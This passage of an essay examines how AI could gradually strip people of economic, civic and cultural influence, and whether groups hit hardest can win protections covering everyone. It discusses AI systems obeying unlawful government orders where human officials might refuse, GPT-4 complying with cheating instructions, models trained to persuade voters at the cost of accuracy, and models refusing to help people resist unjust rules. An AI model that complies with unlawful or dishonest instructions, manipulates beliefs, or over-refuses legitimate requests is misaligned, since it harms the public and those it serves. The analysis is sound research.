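# Concentrated and diffuse losses of human influence to AI, and whether protections won by the hardest-hit groups can cover everyone

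## Concentrated losses, diffuse losses and the defense of human influence

Many researchers expect people to lose both work and influence to artificial intelligence (AI). Particular occupations, creative trades and towns stand to lose work first. Influence is shared by everyone, and includes the weight of a vote, a government's need to care what the public wants, and a hand in shaping culture. People often organize and fight when they lose a livelihood, but mostly don't when their votes come to count for slightly less, which many of them may never notice. Writers on AI risk took up this loss of influence only recently, whereas economists and political scientists have studied which groups manage to defend themselves since the 1960s. Both literatures bear on the practical question of whether the protections that the hardest-hit groups win can also cover everyone else.

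Human influence is people's ability to affect what economies, governments and cultures do. People exert some of it deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and the rest without trying, because economies and governments cannot run without their work.

### The gradual disempowerment argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) named the loss of this influence and gave the standard argument for how it could happen. It describes people losing influence step by step, without a sudden takeover, as AI replaces them in the economy, the culture and the state. This can happen even if no AI system seeks power, as long as firms, officials and customers keep choosing whatever works better or costs less.

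The argument starts from the observation that large institutions currently serve people fairly well, though nothing guarantees it. They do so partly because of deliberate action and partly because they depend on people. Someone who wants a coffee can usually buy one because farmers, drivers and baristas work for pay and the customer has earned money too. None of them needs to care about the customer. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, and labor has received about 60% of GDP for over a century, so human wants and work drive most economic activity.

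Governments also depend on people. They need taxpayers, soldiers, clerks and a public that mostly complies without force. Following the sociologist Charles Tilly and others, Kulveit and colleagues trace public schooling and wider political rights partly to that need. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police, and those people can refuse orders. Culture has been limited in a similar but looser way, because ideas that ruined the communities holding them tended to disappear with those communities. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this unplanned dependence matters more than elections do, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever lived without it.

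Replacing human work directly reduces institutions' dependence on people, and it also weakens deliberate action such as strikes. A strike has force because the employer loses production. If AI can do the work the next morning, the employer loses little. A group's leverage is the harm it can cause by withdrawing its work, votes, purchases or data. Boycotts also lose force when households account for a smaller share of spending. Elections can continue unchanged while officials rely on AI to draft and interpret the law, and a government funded by taxes from AI companies risks less by ignoring its voters.

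For that last step, Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, whose governments live on oil or similar income and so need their citizens less. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue that legislatures should tax AI early, while they still have a reason to look after the public. The comparison is suggestive but partial, because oil states still need people to run their ministries and police. Norway was also a settled democracy before it found oil and remained one afterward.

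How much influence people lose depends heavily on how completely AI replaces their work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to work the machines could not do. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete across nearly all mental work, which would leave people much less to move to. If some necessary work still requires people, they keep some leverage. Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but have less and less influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls such a loss permanent only if people have lost both meaningful influence and every realistic means of regaining it. People could lose both and still hold formal authority.

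In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that the feedback loops in these scenarios only ever make things worse, as if the public would watch its own decline without organizing. He doubts, based on history, that people would be so passive. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate this objection and answer that companies gaining from AI will use the money to shape policy and opinion, so the institutions people would use to resist will come under pressure at the same time.

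Both sides may be right, but about different losses. The largest episodes Jedlička cites, from the machine-breaking of English textile workers in 1811–1812 to Hollywood writers' recent contract fight, involve people whose livelihoods were at stake. He also mentions hunger strikes and attempts to poison training data, but concedes that current protests are too small to halt the spread of AI. His evidence gives good reason to expect resistance from people who lose their work, but much less reason to expect it from people who each lose a little influence.

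### Why the larger loss can have the weaker defenders

A concentrated loss is large for each person affected and falls on a group small or distinct enough for its members to recognize one another. A diffuse loss spreads so widely, or each person feels it so faintly, that few have reason to organize against it. Most losses fall between the two.

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why this difference matters so much. He disputed the common assumption that people with a shared interest will act on it. In a large group, one person's contribution makes no noticeable difference, and if the campaign succeeds, even those who gave nothing benefit. As a group grows, each member gets a smaller share of the gain, a few members are less likely to gain enough to justify acting on their own, and organizing becomes harder. Olson concluded that large groups act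 only under compulsion, as when a union can require dues, or when members get a separate personal reward for joining. A group that has already organized for another purpose has done much of the work of organizing. Consumers and taxpayers have no such organization, and Olson counted them among the "forgotten groups" who suffer in silence. He admitted that the theory was less useful for charities, churches and mass movements, where people give for reasons other than gain.

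The political scientist James Q. Wilson thought the outcome also depends on who bears the costs. As *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (Gustavsson, 1980) describes his scheme, a policy's costs and benefits can each be narrow or wide, which gives four combinations. Narrow benefits at wide cost produce what the course notes *A Framework for Considering Where and How Policy Is Determined* call client politics, in which a trade quietly obtains a favor and the public hardly notices the cost. When both are narrow, organized interests oppose each other, and when both are wide, there is open public debate. The fourth combination, wide benefits at the expense of a few, is the hardest to explain by Olson's logic, but Congress passed car safety laws of this kind in the 1960s over the objections of well-organized businesses. Wilson's explanation was that a crisis or scandal, together with a politician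 or campaigner who can name a villain, sometimes makes up for a lack of organization. A law restraining AI companies for everyone's benefit would belong in this fourth category, while a law reserving work for one profession would be closer to client politics.

Suppose that a change in how firms use AI costs 100,000 workers $20,000 a year each, or $2 billion in total, and costs 200 million members of the public $20 a year each, or $4 billion. The public loses twice as much in total, but each worker has a thousand times as much at stake. A worker can sensibly spend evenings and savings on a campaign, while for a member of the public, even an hour or two spent reading about the change is worth more than the $20 at stake. If everyone gave 1% of a year's loss, the workers would raise $20 million in gifts of $200. The public would raise $40 million in gifts of 20 cents, but each gift would cost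 more than that to collect. The OpenStax textbook chapter *Special Interest Politics* gives a more lopsided example, in which ten companies facing a total of $80 million in costs lobby much harder than 340 million people who stand to gain a total of $3.4 billion from cleaner air.

The workers' advantage is not automatic, though, because 100,000 people are also a large group by Olson's standard. A $200 gift pays for itself only if it raises the chance of saving that year's $20,000 by at least one percentage point, and one gift among 100,000 will not do that. The size of the loss gets the workers' attention, but they need a union, a professional association or something similar to turn that attention into a campaign.

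The example also makes the public's position look better than it is, because a loss of influence can't be priced the way a $20 loss can. When a vote or a threatened boycott comes to count for less, nothing shows people how much they have lost. Kulveit and colleagues note that there is no outside reference point for measuring how well an economy or a state serves people. They propose proxies, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, but such a proxy is unlikely to move anyone to protest.

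The loss may also come late. In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise early in automation and then collapse before it is complete, so someone watching their own pay would see no cause for alarm until near the end.

Most important, people who lose influence also lose the means of resisting further loss. In the invented example, the 200 million people could notice after ten years that they had each lost $200, and vote the change down with all the power they had at the start. People who have been losing influence to AI for ten years cannot count on still having that power, so if the public delays, it may lose its ability to respond.

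### Five features that place a loss on the spectrum

Few losses are purely concentrated or purely diffuse. Five features largely determine where a loss falls between the two: the stake per person, the number of people affected, how easily they can blame AI, whether they already have an organization, and timing. Several of these resemble factors in Douglas Arnold's 1990 study of the US Congress. According to Wikisum's *Arnold*, a set of student notes on the book, he held that whether voters come to care about a policy depends on the size, timing and nearness of its effects and on whether someone articulate stirs them up.

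A loss matters more to people when it is large relative to what they have. Losing most of a salary changes how a person lives, while a slightly less responsive legislature doesn't change a voter's daily routine. A bigger group has more votes, but it is harder to organize and its members are less likely to know one another. Location also matters, because a thousand job losses that everyone would notice in one town may go unnoticed when spread across a country. This fits Arnold's remark that people first grasp a recession when a neighbor is laid off.

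Jedlička observes that whether AI caused a round of layoffs matters less than whom the public holds responsible. This may make the early stages of replacement hard to contest. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI systems working alone. A translator who loses a client to a colleague with better software will appear to have lost to the colleague. Where harms are diffuse or hard to trace, the people affected may depend on someone else to complain for them. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) finds public-interest groups doing this for whole populations.

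The same study finds that unions, professional bodies and groups of employees often act before any harm has reached them, to defend standards or on ethical grounds. One of its cases is the 2021 boycott over Project Nimbus, Google's cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government. An existing organization can therefore start a fight earlier, and sometimes make it about more than its members' pay. Without an organization, even people who suffer a severe loss may not protest. Olson named migrant farm laborers as a group with urgent common interests and no lobby to represent them.

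Sudden losses attract more notice than slow ones, and in Arnold's account, voters see a policy's early effects far better than its later ones. People also need to notice a loss while they still have the leverage to resist it. Kulveit and colleagues add that limits on AI get harder to maintain as AI improves, because each limit then means giving up more value and gives firms more reason to get around it. They therefore regard most such limits as stopgaps. A group that notices its loss early has an advantage over one that notices late, even if the late group's loss is far greater.

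### Two questions about any protection

When a group resists and wins a protection, two questions help show its value to everyone else. The first is who can invoke it. A general protection is a rule or institution that people outside the group that fought for it can also use or benefit from. A clause in one union's contract may protect its members very well but give customers, freelancers and workers in other industries nothing to appeal to.

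The second question is whether the protection preserves a say in decisions, or only a job, a payment or a service. Compensation gives people money or services for a loss but no added say over the decisions that caused it. Restoring influence gives them an enforceable say, such as a vote, a veto, or a right to bargain or challenge a decision. People seem to care about both. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of 33 parliaments, cites research finding that workers facing automation tend to support compensation, and also reports that citizens have preferences about the pace, direction and terms of technological change.

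A protection can cover everyone without giving them influence. A monthly payment to every adult would give no one a say, while a union's veto over new software gives a real say to a few thousand people. The payment might even reduce influence. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state that becomes the main distributor of wealth from AI gains leverage over the people who depend on its payments.

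## Losses that fall on particular occupations, creative trades and places

By late 2026, the evidence that AI had taken people's work was strongest for call centers and online freelancers, and more doubtful for office hiring. For several creative trades, most of the evidence came from what members told their own associations. Towns that oppose data centers are a different case, because their residents mostly object to the building itself and the power and water it would use.

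### Call centers

A customer service chatbot can attempt nearly everything a call center agent does, so call centers should show the effects of AI early. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026), from the workforce data vendor Revelio Labs, put the industry's worldwide headcount 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount was lower than a year earlier in only the latest eight of the firm's 70 quarter-end readings since 2009, and the most recent fall was the steepest.

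The decline began in high-income countries as AI chatbots spread. That timing proves little by itself, but a comparison within middle-income countries is more informative. Before ChatGPT was released in late 2022, call center headcount in those countries moved with other office and administrative work. Afterward it stalled or fell while other white-collar work kept growing. Something specific to call centers changed, and chatbots are the obvious candidate.

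The Philippines does not fit the pattern. Sellers (2026), in *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*, reported that the country's outsourcing industry was still growing in August, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had predicted that customer support would be "totally gone". A May article in Fortune (2026) gives two explanations for the growth of offshore call centers. The economist Emma Harrington suggests that AI makes it easier to buy work across language barriers, much as automatic translation of eBay listings once raised exports by 17.5%. The sociologist Benjamin Shestakofsky thinks AI may not yet be good enough to do the work. Either explanation could be true even if the total number of call center jobs worldwide is falling, because rich countries could be losing more jobs than poorer ones gain. But if Shestakofsky is right, the growth will last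 only until the technology improves.

People who leave call centers in the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied seldom move up. Of those who find other work, 10.8% reach technical support, customer success or software and data jobs, where median pay is 7% to 13% higher. Half go to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. International Labour Organization research cited by Revelio Labs found that the jobs most exposed to automation in lower-income countries are few but have given women and young people a way into steady work.

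The loss per person is therefore substantial and easy to blame on a chatbot, but organizing is harder. Many call-center agents work for contractors such as TP, which aims to save €150–170 million a year through AI and other cost cuts. A bank that hires such a contractor can send its calls to a chatbot without dismissing anyone itself. The agents are also citizens of many countries, so they have no common legislature to lobby.

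### Lost tasks and lost jobs

In most occupations, AI takes over some tasks and leaves others. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) used US résumés and job postings from 2010 to 2023 to study how this affects jobs. They identified the employees who built AI applications at each firm, worked out what those applications did, and matched the applications to the tasks of each occupation. Firms then asked less often for the skills those tasks required. A one-standard-deviation rise in a task's exposure to AI, a typical difference between tasks, cut relative demand for its skills by 2%.

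AI's effect on a job depends on how many of the job's tasks it can do. If software files the expense reports, workers can spend the time on other tasks and may become more productive. A customer service chatbot can do most of an agent's tasks, leaving few others to move to. Hampole and colleagues estimate that a one-standard-deviation rise in an occupation's average exposure to AI cut its share of a firm's employment by about 14.5% over five years, while a similar rise in the concentration of that exposure in a few tasks raised the share by about 7.5%. To isolate the effect of AI, they compared firms that traditionally recruited from different universities. Some universities happened to produce more AI graduates, which made AI cheaper to adopt for the firms that recruited there.

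Firms that adopted AI grew faster and hired more people. Within firms, the most exposed occupations shrank by about 3.1% relative to the least exposed, but the growth of the adopting firms slightly more than offset this. Business, finance and engineering, the worst-hit fields, lost nearly 2% of their employment share over five years.

A loss of that size would be unlikely to start a movement. But the adoption data end in 2023 and mostly predate generative AI, and the result is reassuring only if workers have other tasks to turn to. If newer systems can do most of the tasks in an office job, the same model predicts losses more like those in call centers.

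Schmidt, Seegmiller and colleagues (*Technology and Labor Markets*, 2025) applied a simpler version of the model to almost two centuries of patents and occupations. Over the twentieth century, new technology favored occupations with better-paid and better-educated workers, and those with more women. They forecast that AI will do the opposite, on the assumption that it mainly automates mental tasks that don't need much experience. If they are right, the people who lose out will on average have more education, and more money to put into a campaign, than the factory and farm workers earlier machines replaced.

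### Jobs that employers never filled

*Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report, gives the largest estimate of lost office work. It was published by the Burning Glass Institute, a labor market research group, and RAISE US, which former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded. According to Irwin and Brown's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026), the report puts US white-collar employment at about 31.9 million, 1.5 million below its 2005–2019 growth trend. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say the shortfall came mostly from employers hiring fewer people, not from layoffs.

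It is uncertain how much of this AI caused. The 1.5 million figure assumes the old trend could have continued, and the researchers name higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. The timing gives these explanations some support. The Burning Glass Institute's *Axios Macro* (2026) dates job losses in the core white-collar sectors to late 2022, when ChatGPT had barely come out, so AI can hardly have started the decline. Job advertisements point more toward AI. In industries that use AI widely, entry-level jobs' share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while in the broader economy it hardly changed.

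*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) tracked individual workers month by month through September 2025, using payroll records from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider. Among workers aged 22–25, employment in AI-exposed occupations fell by 16% in relative terms. Experienced workers' employment stayed stable, and firms adjusted mainly through headcount, not pay. The estimate controls for shocks to each firm as a whole, so the decline can't be explained by companies shrinking overall. The result also held when technology firms were excluded. This is better evidence of AI's role than the national shortfall, although firms that had hired too many junior programmers could still account for part of the decline.

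Research has not settled whether AI is causing graduate unemployment. *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market* (Hill, 2026) describes work linking college majors to employment and earnings. That work strengthens the case that AI is to blame, but does not rule out the technology industry's hiring correction as the cause instead. A week later, *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect* (Hale, 2026) covered a report that AI was not the main cause.

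The sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in summer 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 9% said they had received a promotion or other advancement related to it, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). A graduate whom nobody hired would also truthfully report no loss, because they had no job to lose.

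People whom firms never hired are very hard to organize. Unlike workers at a plant that closes, who share an employer, a layoff date and often a union, they have none of these in common, and an organizer has no list of their names. An applicant with forty rejections cannot tell which of those firms would have hired them in 2019, and a job that is never advertised produces no rejection. Missing a first job can deprive a young person of years of experience, but they can just as easily blame interest rates or a badly chosen degree. Many of the people affected will eventually find other work and stop thinking of themselves as losers from AI. Existing unions mostly represent people who already have jobs, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little loss among experienced workers.

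### Creative trades

Some of the best measurements of creative losses come from online freelance platforms, which record clients' requests and payments. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) collects several results. Demirci and colleagues found that postings for writing and coding work that AI could automate fell by 21% compared with more manual jobs, while postings for image creation fell by 17%. Hui and colleagues found that artists, including good ones, lost employment and earnings after image generators appeared. Teutloff and colleagues found that demand for writing and translation fell, most steeply for short jobs.

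Many of these studies compare exposed occupations with less exposed ones before and after a new AI tool appears, which removes the effect of anything that affected both. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) also reports that translators' earnings fell without much change in their prices, so they were evidently getting less work.

*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* measures activity and attention on Pixiv, a platform for anime and manga art. After a prominent image generator launched, illustrators who did not adopt AI as their main tool uploaded significantly fewer works, and illustrations drew fewer bookmarks. Comic artists were less affected because a comic needs a consistent style from one panel to the next, though better image models may remove that advantage. Fewer bookmarks can hurt an artist's business, but bookmarks don't measure income.

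Surveys of creative workers' income show mixed results. In a Nikkei survey of about 300 Japanese visual creators in spring 2026, 22% said AI had reduced their income over the past year, mainly through fewer corporate orders, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Impact*. PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026) reports that 58% of respondents to an Association of Photographers survey in Britain said they had lost work to AI, but that respondents' income had risen by 10%. The Daily Cartoonist (2025) reported that median earnings were rising for full-time illustrators in the US and UK, while part-timers' earnings were shrinking.

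These answers are consistent with one another. A photographer can lose a commission to AI and still have a better year overall, and people who have left the trade don't fill in its surveys. Only a fifth of the members of the photographers' association replied, and those who had lost work had more reason to reply.

There is less evidence about musicians and voice actors, because none of these platform studies or income surveys measures their earnings. Creative Boom's *Brave New World?* describes a report on cancelled commissions and disappearing jobs by five UK creators' groups, who gathered evidence from more than 10,000 people in illustration, writing, music, photography and performance. According to MLex's *Generative AI leading to new kind of industrial collapse*, a third of illustrators had lost commissions. The groups themselves use the word "collapse", which is stronger than the earnings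 figures for full-time illustrators support. An analysis of early labor market data published by the Association for Cultural Economics International points more to a change in what creative workers do than to a sudden fall in their wages, though it does not rule out unequal losses later.

Even so, illustrators' and photographers' losses are more concentrated than those of most office workers. Their trades are small and already have associations. They also have a specific complaint, that AI companies used their pictures without permission. The photographers' association found 46% fewer publicly visible photos on members' websites and thought the most likely reason was fear of scraping.

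Freelancers who know each other only as competitors on a platform have a much weaker basis for organizing. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) draws on interviews with 30 of them in Bangladesh. Most used generative AI, and most of the users expected it to shrink their market, but they usually supposed that it would replace other people. Freelancers who expect to outlast their competitors have little reason to organize with them. The study suggests that this confidence may be misplaced, because once clients have the same tools, they base the price on the faster working time. In Creative Boom's *Illustrator pricing in 2026*, a survey of 403 artists, one described a similar problem, complaining that clients expect quick work to be cheap even when the speed comes from 25 years of experience.

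### Places

The places that lose jobs to AI are probably not the places where its data centers are built. Hampole and colleagues found the most exposure in well-paid office occupations, so large cities with many such jobs should have the most work at risk. That is only an inference from the mix of occupations, because a city's losses also depend on whether its firms adopt AI and grow. Places with little exposure could also lose work. In the same study, food preparation and serving lost employment share because employers in that field adopted less AI and grew more slowly. Neither kind of place has an obvious event to protest against. For example, residents of a city may not notice for years that a thousand offices are each hiring one fewer graduate.

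A proposed data center has an address, a developer and usually a public hearing, so residents can object before construction starts, and their town government can often refuse the project. A January 2026 report in Fortune describes angry crowds at once-quiet board meetings in farming towns and suburbs, and communities learning from each other's fights. The Week's *The data center backlash* counts at least 67 towns with temporary bans by mid-2026. Monterey Park, California, became the first US city to ban data centers permanently.

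On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and went against the centers in 40 of them (Bonatesta, *Voters favored limiting data center development*, 2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments. The result is one-sided partly because such measures reach the ballot where people already care about the issue, so it should not be read as a national poll. Nine of the 40 votes were non-binding.

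Most of the binding wins help only the neighbors. Voters approved five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. A developer that one town rejects can try the next county, where other people would live with the noise and water use. Voters in Perry, Ohio, required developers seeking certain tax incentives to give the community financial guarantees, which protect its money.

Two cities have given residents a lasting say over large projects. Janesville, Wisconsin, now requires a public vote on one particular site if the project costs more than $450 million. Grove City, Ohio, requires voter approval for any development that covers more than 50 acres, draws more than 20 megawatts of power or needs more than half a million gallons of water a day. The Grove City rule also covers projects unrelated to AI, but only the city's residents can use it.

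The neighbors' interests overlap most with everyone else's on electricity prices. If a utility builds power plants and lines for a data center and spreads the cost over all its customers, households hundreds of miles away pay too. A rule that charged those costs to the data center would protect every customer, including people who never went to a meeting. None of the 41 measures sets such a rule. Towns seldom could, because state regulators approve the rates of most large utilities. A campaign for fair prices therefore has to persuade a state commission, where a few hundred determined residents have less influence than they do at a town meeting. Such a rule also wouldn't give people any say over how companies use AI.

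Local refusals may still have a larger combined effect. In the first quarter of 2026, opponents delayed or blocked at least 75 projects worth $130 billion, according to a Data Center Watch count that Fortune (2026) reported in June. The largest US technology companies planned $725 billion in capital spending for the year. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since projects take years to build and some blocked ones will move elsewhere, but losses on that scale are hard for the companies to ignore. Only 8% of Americans live near a data center, and many opponents live farther away. Of all these groups, residents have gone furthest in drawing in people with little personally at stake.

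The table rates each group on the five features that make a loss concentrated or diffuse. The ratings are judgments from the evidence above.

| Group | Stake per person | People affected | Blaming AI | Organization | Timing | Place on the spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call center agents | Large for those who leave | Many, in many countries | Fairly easy | Weak across borders | Steady decline since 2023 peak | Middle |
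| Office workers who lose tasks | Small through 2023 | Very many | Hard | Varies | Slow | Diffuse |
| Young people whom firms never hired | Large but hard to see | Unknown share of 1.5 million missing US jobs | Hard | None | Gradual | Diffuse, despite the stake |
| Illustrators and photographers | Uneven, worse for part-timers | Few | Easy | Trade associations | Within a few years | Fairly concentrated |
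| Platform writers and translators | Large for some | Many, worldwide | Fairly easy | Very weak | Soon after new tools appear | Middle |
| Neighbors of a planned data center | Large | Few per site | Very easy | Town government | Known before construction | Concentrated |

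## Losses of civic, cultural and political influence that everyone shares

An illustrator who loses a commission knows which client left, but nobody is notified when a ministry employs fewer people who might refuse an unlawful order, when software picks more of what people read, or when legislators have less reason to care what voters want. These losses also affect people whose jobs are safe. There is fair evidence that government offices and the media have begun to change in this way, but almost none yet that AI has made legislators less responsive to voters.

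### The power to refuse an order

A government order passes through many people before it affects anyone. *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans*, an essay on the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, points out that new presidents' sweeping executive orders often have no real effect at first, because civil servants have to put them into practice. These officials can ask for a legal opinion, stall, refuse or call a reporter.

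O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, explain why American officials sometimes refuse to break the law. The law protects them from punishment for refusing, a later administration could prosecute them if they complied, and they have their own moral and political commitments. An AI system doing the same job would by default have none of these reasons to refuse. O'Keefe and colleagues expect governments to build such systems to obey and keep secrets, and suspect that officials would come to prefer them for their most controversial work.

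Only insiders can refuse an official order or leak evidence of abuse, and few citizens will ever be in that position, but this check on power protects all of them. The My Lai massacre, the abuses at Abu Ghraib and the surveillance that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013 all came to light because insiders spoke up. The check also works when nobody uses it, since a leader who expects refusals may never give the order.

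Soldiers have the same power, with higher stakes. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a warning of incoming American missiles to be false and reported a malfunction instead of an attack. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that such human control was necessary to avoid nuclear war, and asks whether AI systems in charge of weapons could allow for such disobedience.

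Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, observes that people who seize power illegitimately have always needed many others to cooperate. Suppose an unlawful scheme needs 100 officials, and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing. The chance that all of them cooperate is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If copies of one AI model do all 100 jobs, they will tend to make the same decision, and the chance that none refuses could be close to 95%. Real officials' decisions are not independent either, and fear may lead a whole office to comply, but officials differ from each other far more than copies of a model do.

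Governments have started to automate, but it is hard to tell how much judgment they have handed over to AI. The Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* reports that the US executive branch listed 3,611 uses of AI in April 2026, about half of them deployed or in pilot. Many of these uses may not involve any decision that an official could have refused. The Dutch government plans to cut 25,000 civil service jobs, about 15%, with the help of AI, according to The Straits Times' *Can AI replace government jobs?* (2026).

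The Dutch plan exempts the police and the armed forces, so people would still do the work in which refusal can save lives most directly. But Dutch tax officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, which shows that civilian offices can also do serious harm and that human staff often fail to refuse. The Regulatory Review's *Challenges of the Chainsaw Approach to Public Sector Automation* (2025) warns that an agency that loses much of its expertise through mass layoffs before automating will struggle to oversee the systems that replace its staff.

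Experiments have found that machines can be more obedient than people. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, asked people to write instructions for reporting die rolls, where higher reported numbers earned more money. Other people and several language models carried out the instructions, and the human agents earned a bonus for complying. When the instructions called for outright cheating, 42% of the human agents complied, against 93% for GPT-4, according to the Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty*. In a game about tax evasion, the figures were 26% and 61%.

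The stakes were a few cents and the models are now old, but one finding still matters for government. The warning that best curbed cheating was an explicit ban on misreporting, added to the end of the message from the person giving instructions, and an official who wants something unlawful done will not add it.

A leader may not even have to give the unlawful order. When participants reported their own die rolls, about 95% were honest. When they delegated the reports by setting a dial somewhere between accuracy and profit, only about 15% chose full honesty. A minister could likewise set a target for savings on benefits and never tell anyone to break the law. (When people wrote their instructions in ordinary language, however, there was no clear sign that they asked machines to cheat more often than they asked other people.)

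Newer models refuse some requests for help in taking power from others. Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *PowerBench*, made such requests to 24 models, which declined 23.6% of the time. The models declined 13.8% of requests when an individual would lose power and 41.3% when a whole society would. They were also more reluctant when the user claimed to be an AI agent, which may help in offices where one system passes orders to another. But these were single requests for advice, and the models were not given orders to carry out. Average refusal rates ranged from 1.3% to 35.2% depending on the model, so anyone planning a power grab could choose one that rarely refuses.

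Models may be stricter with people who resist authority. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, studied requests for help in getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority. Eighteen model configurations refused 75.4% of these requests. That rate can't be compared directly with the *PowerBench* figures, because the prompts and models differ. But a system that refuses to help people break rules, whatever the rule, is more useful to those who write the rules than to those who have good reason to defy them.

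AI companies could try to restore this check on power. Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that power grabs have required, and to refuse to help even if the request comes from Anthropic. It also wants Claude to prefer raising concerns or declining a task to anything more drastic, so Claude would be a better substitute for officials who refuse to take part than for those who leak. Klaassen and Schroeder (2026) object in *The Code Is Not the Law* that the language of constitutions obscures who holds power over the model's behavior. Citizens can't enforce Anthropic's document, and the company can rewrite it. O'Keefe and colleagues raise the possibility of government AI that reports abuses to Congress or complies automatically with court orders, but only as research questions.

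Officials who can block an unlawful order by refusing to carry it out can also stall a lawful policy that voters chose, and the Washington Examiner's complaint that the bureaucracy is slow and unaccountable has wide appeal. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues that well-designed AI could make public institutions more legitimate, provided that people remain responsible for what the institutions do. That seems right for routine work such as processing forms, but it is less reassuring when the people designing the system are the ones who need checking.

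Few people organize to defend this check because its successes, such as an order that a leader decided not to give, are mostly invisible. Its obvious defenders are civil servants, but it is hard to persuade taxpayers to support a campaign to save officials' jobs.

### What people read, hear and believe

Until recently, a song or a rumor spread only if people made it, liked it and passed it on. Kulveit and colleagues describe how AI could take over each of these steps. AI produces material more cheaply, and recommendation systems and assistants choose more of what each person sees. Creators then start writing for those systems. AI output also ends up in the training data of later models, which favors material that is easy for machines to reproduce.

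Kulveit and colleagues give an example in which they consider the harm minor. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody, defensive character that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text became training data. Models from other companies could later take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney persisted partly because it was easy for machines to copy.

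People could keep making art and still lose influence over culture. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but little influence in the states around them.

AI already produces a large share of new writing. The marketing firm Graphite, in *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025), ran a detector on 65,000 English-language web articles and classed about half of the newest ones as mostly AI-written. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, in *AI Use in American Newspapers Is Widespread, Uneven, and Rarely Disclosed* (2025), checked 186,000 articles from the summer of 2025 and found that AI had written all or part of roughly 9%. Of the 100 flagged articles they inspected by hand, only five disclosed the use of AI. Detectors make mistakes, but probably not enough to change the overall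 conclusion.

People's attention has moved much less. Graphite also found that humans had written 86% of the articles that ranked in Google's search results. The music service Deezer reported in November 2025 that 34% of the tracks it received each day were entirely AI-made, but those tracks drew only about 0.5% of streams. For now, much of what AI produces goes unread and unheard. These counts leave out people's conversations with chatbots, which may matter more.

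Those conversations can change political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 models. Training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and instructing it well increased it by up to 27%. The most persuasive models filled their answers with factual claims, but the methods that increased persuasiveness also tended to reduce accuracy.

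Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, ran similar tests before national elections. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points toward her on a 100-point scale, several times the effect that earlier studies had found for campaign advertisements. The shifts in Canada and Poland were around ten points. These effects are large for politics, but the participants had agreed to discuss it with a chatbot, and a campaign would first have to persuade voters to do that.

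In both experiments, a person also decided which side the chatbot would argue, so the results mainly show how influence could move from ordinary people to whoever instructs a popular model. That would still be a loss for nearly everyone. There is much less evidence for Kulveit and colleagues' further worry that culture could come to develop largely among machines.

Organizing against this is difficult because each use of AI is voluntary and usually helps the person using it. Anthropic compares healthy reliance on AI to trusting a good doctor, which is reasonable as long as the trust depends on how reliable the source is. A user can judge whether an answer was useful, but can't see what the public would believe if millions of people had asked someone else. Jedlička expects that people who form attachments to AI companions could even become a constituency that defends the companions.

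### Whether policy follows public opinion

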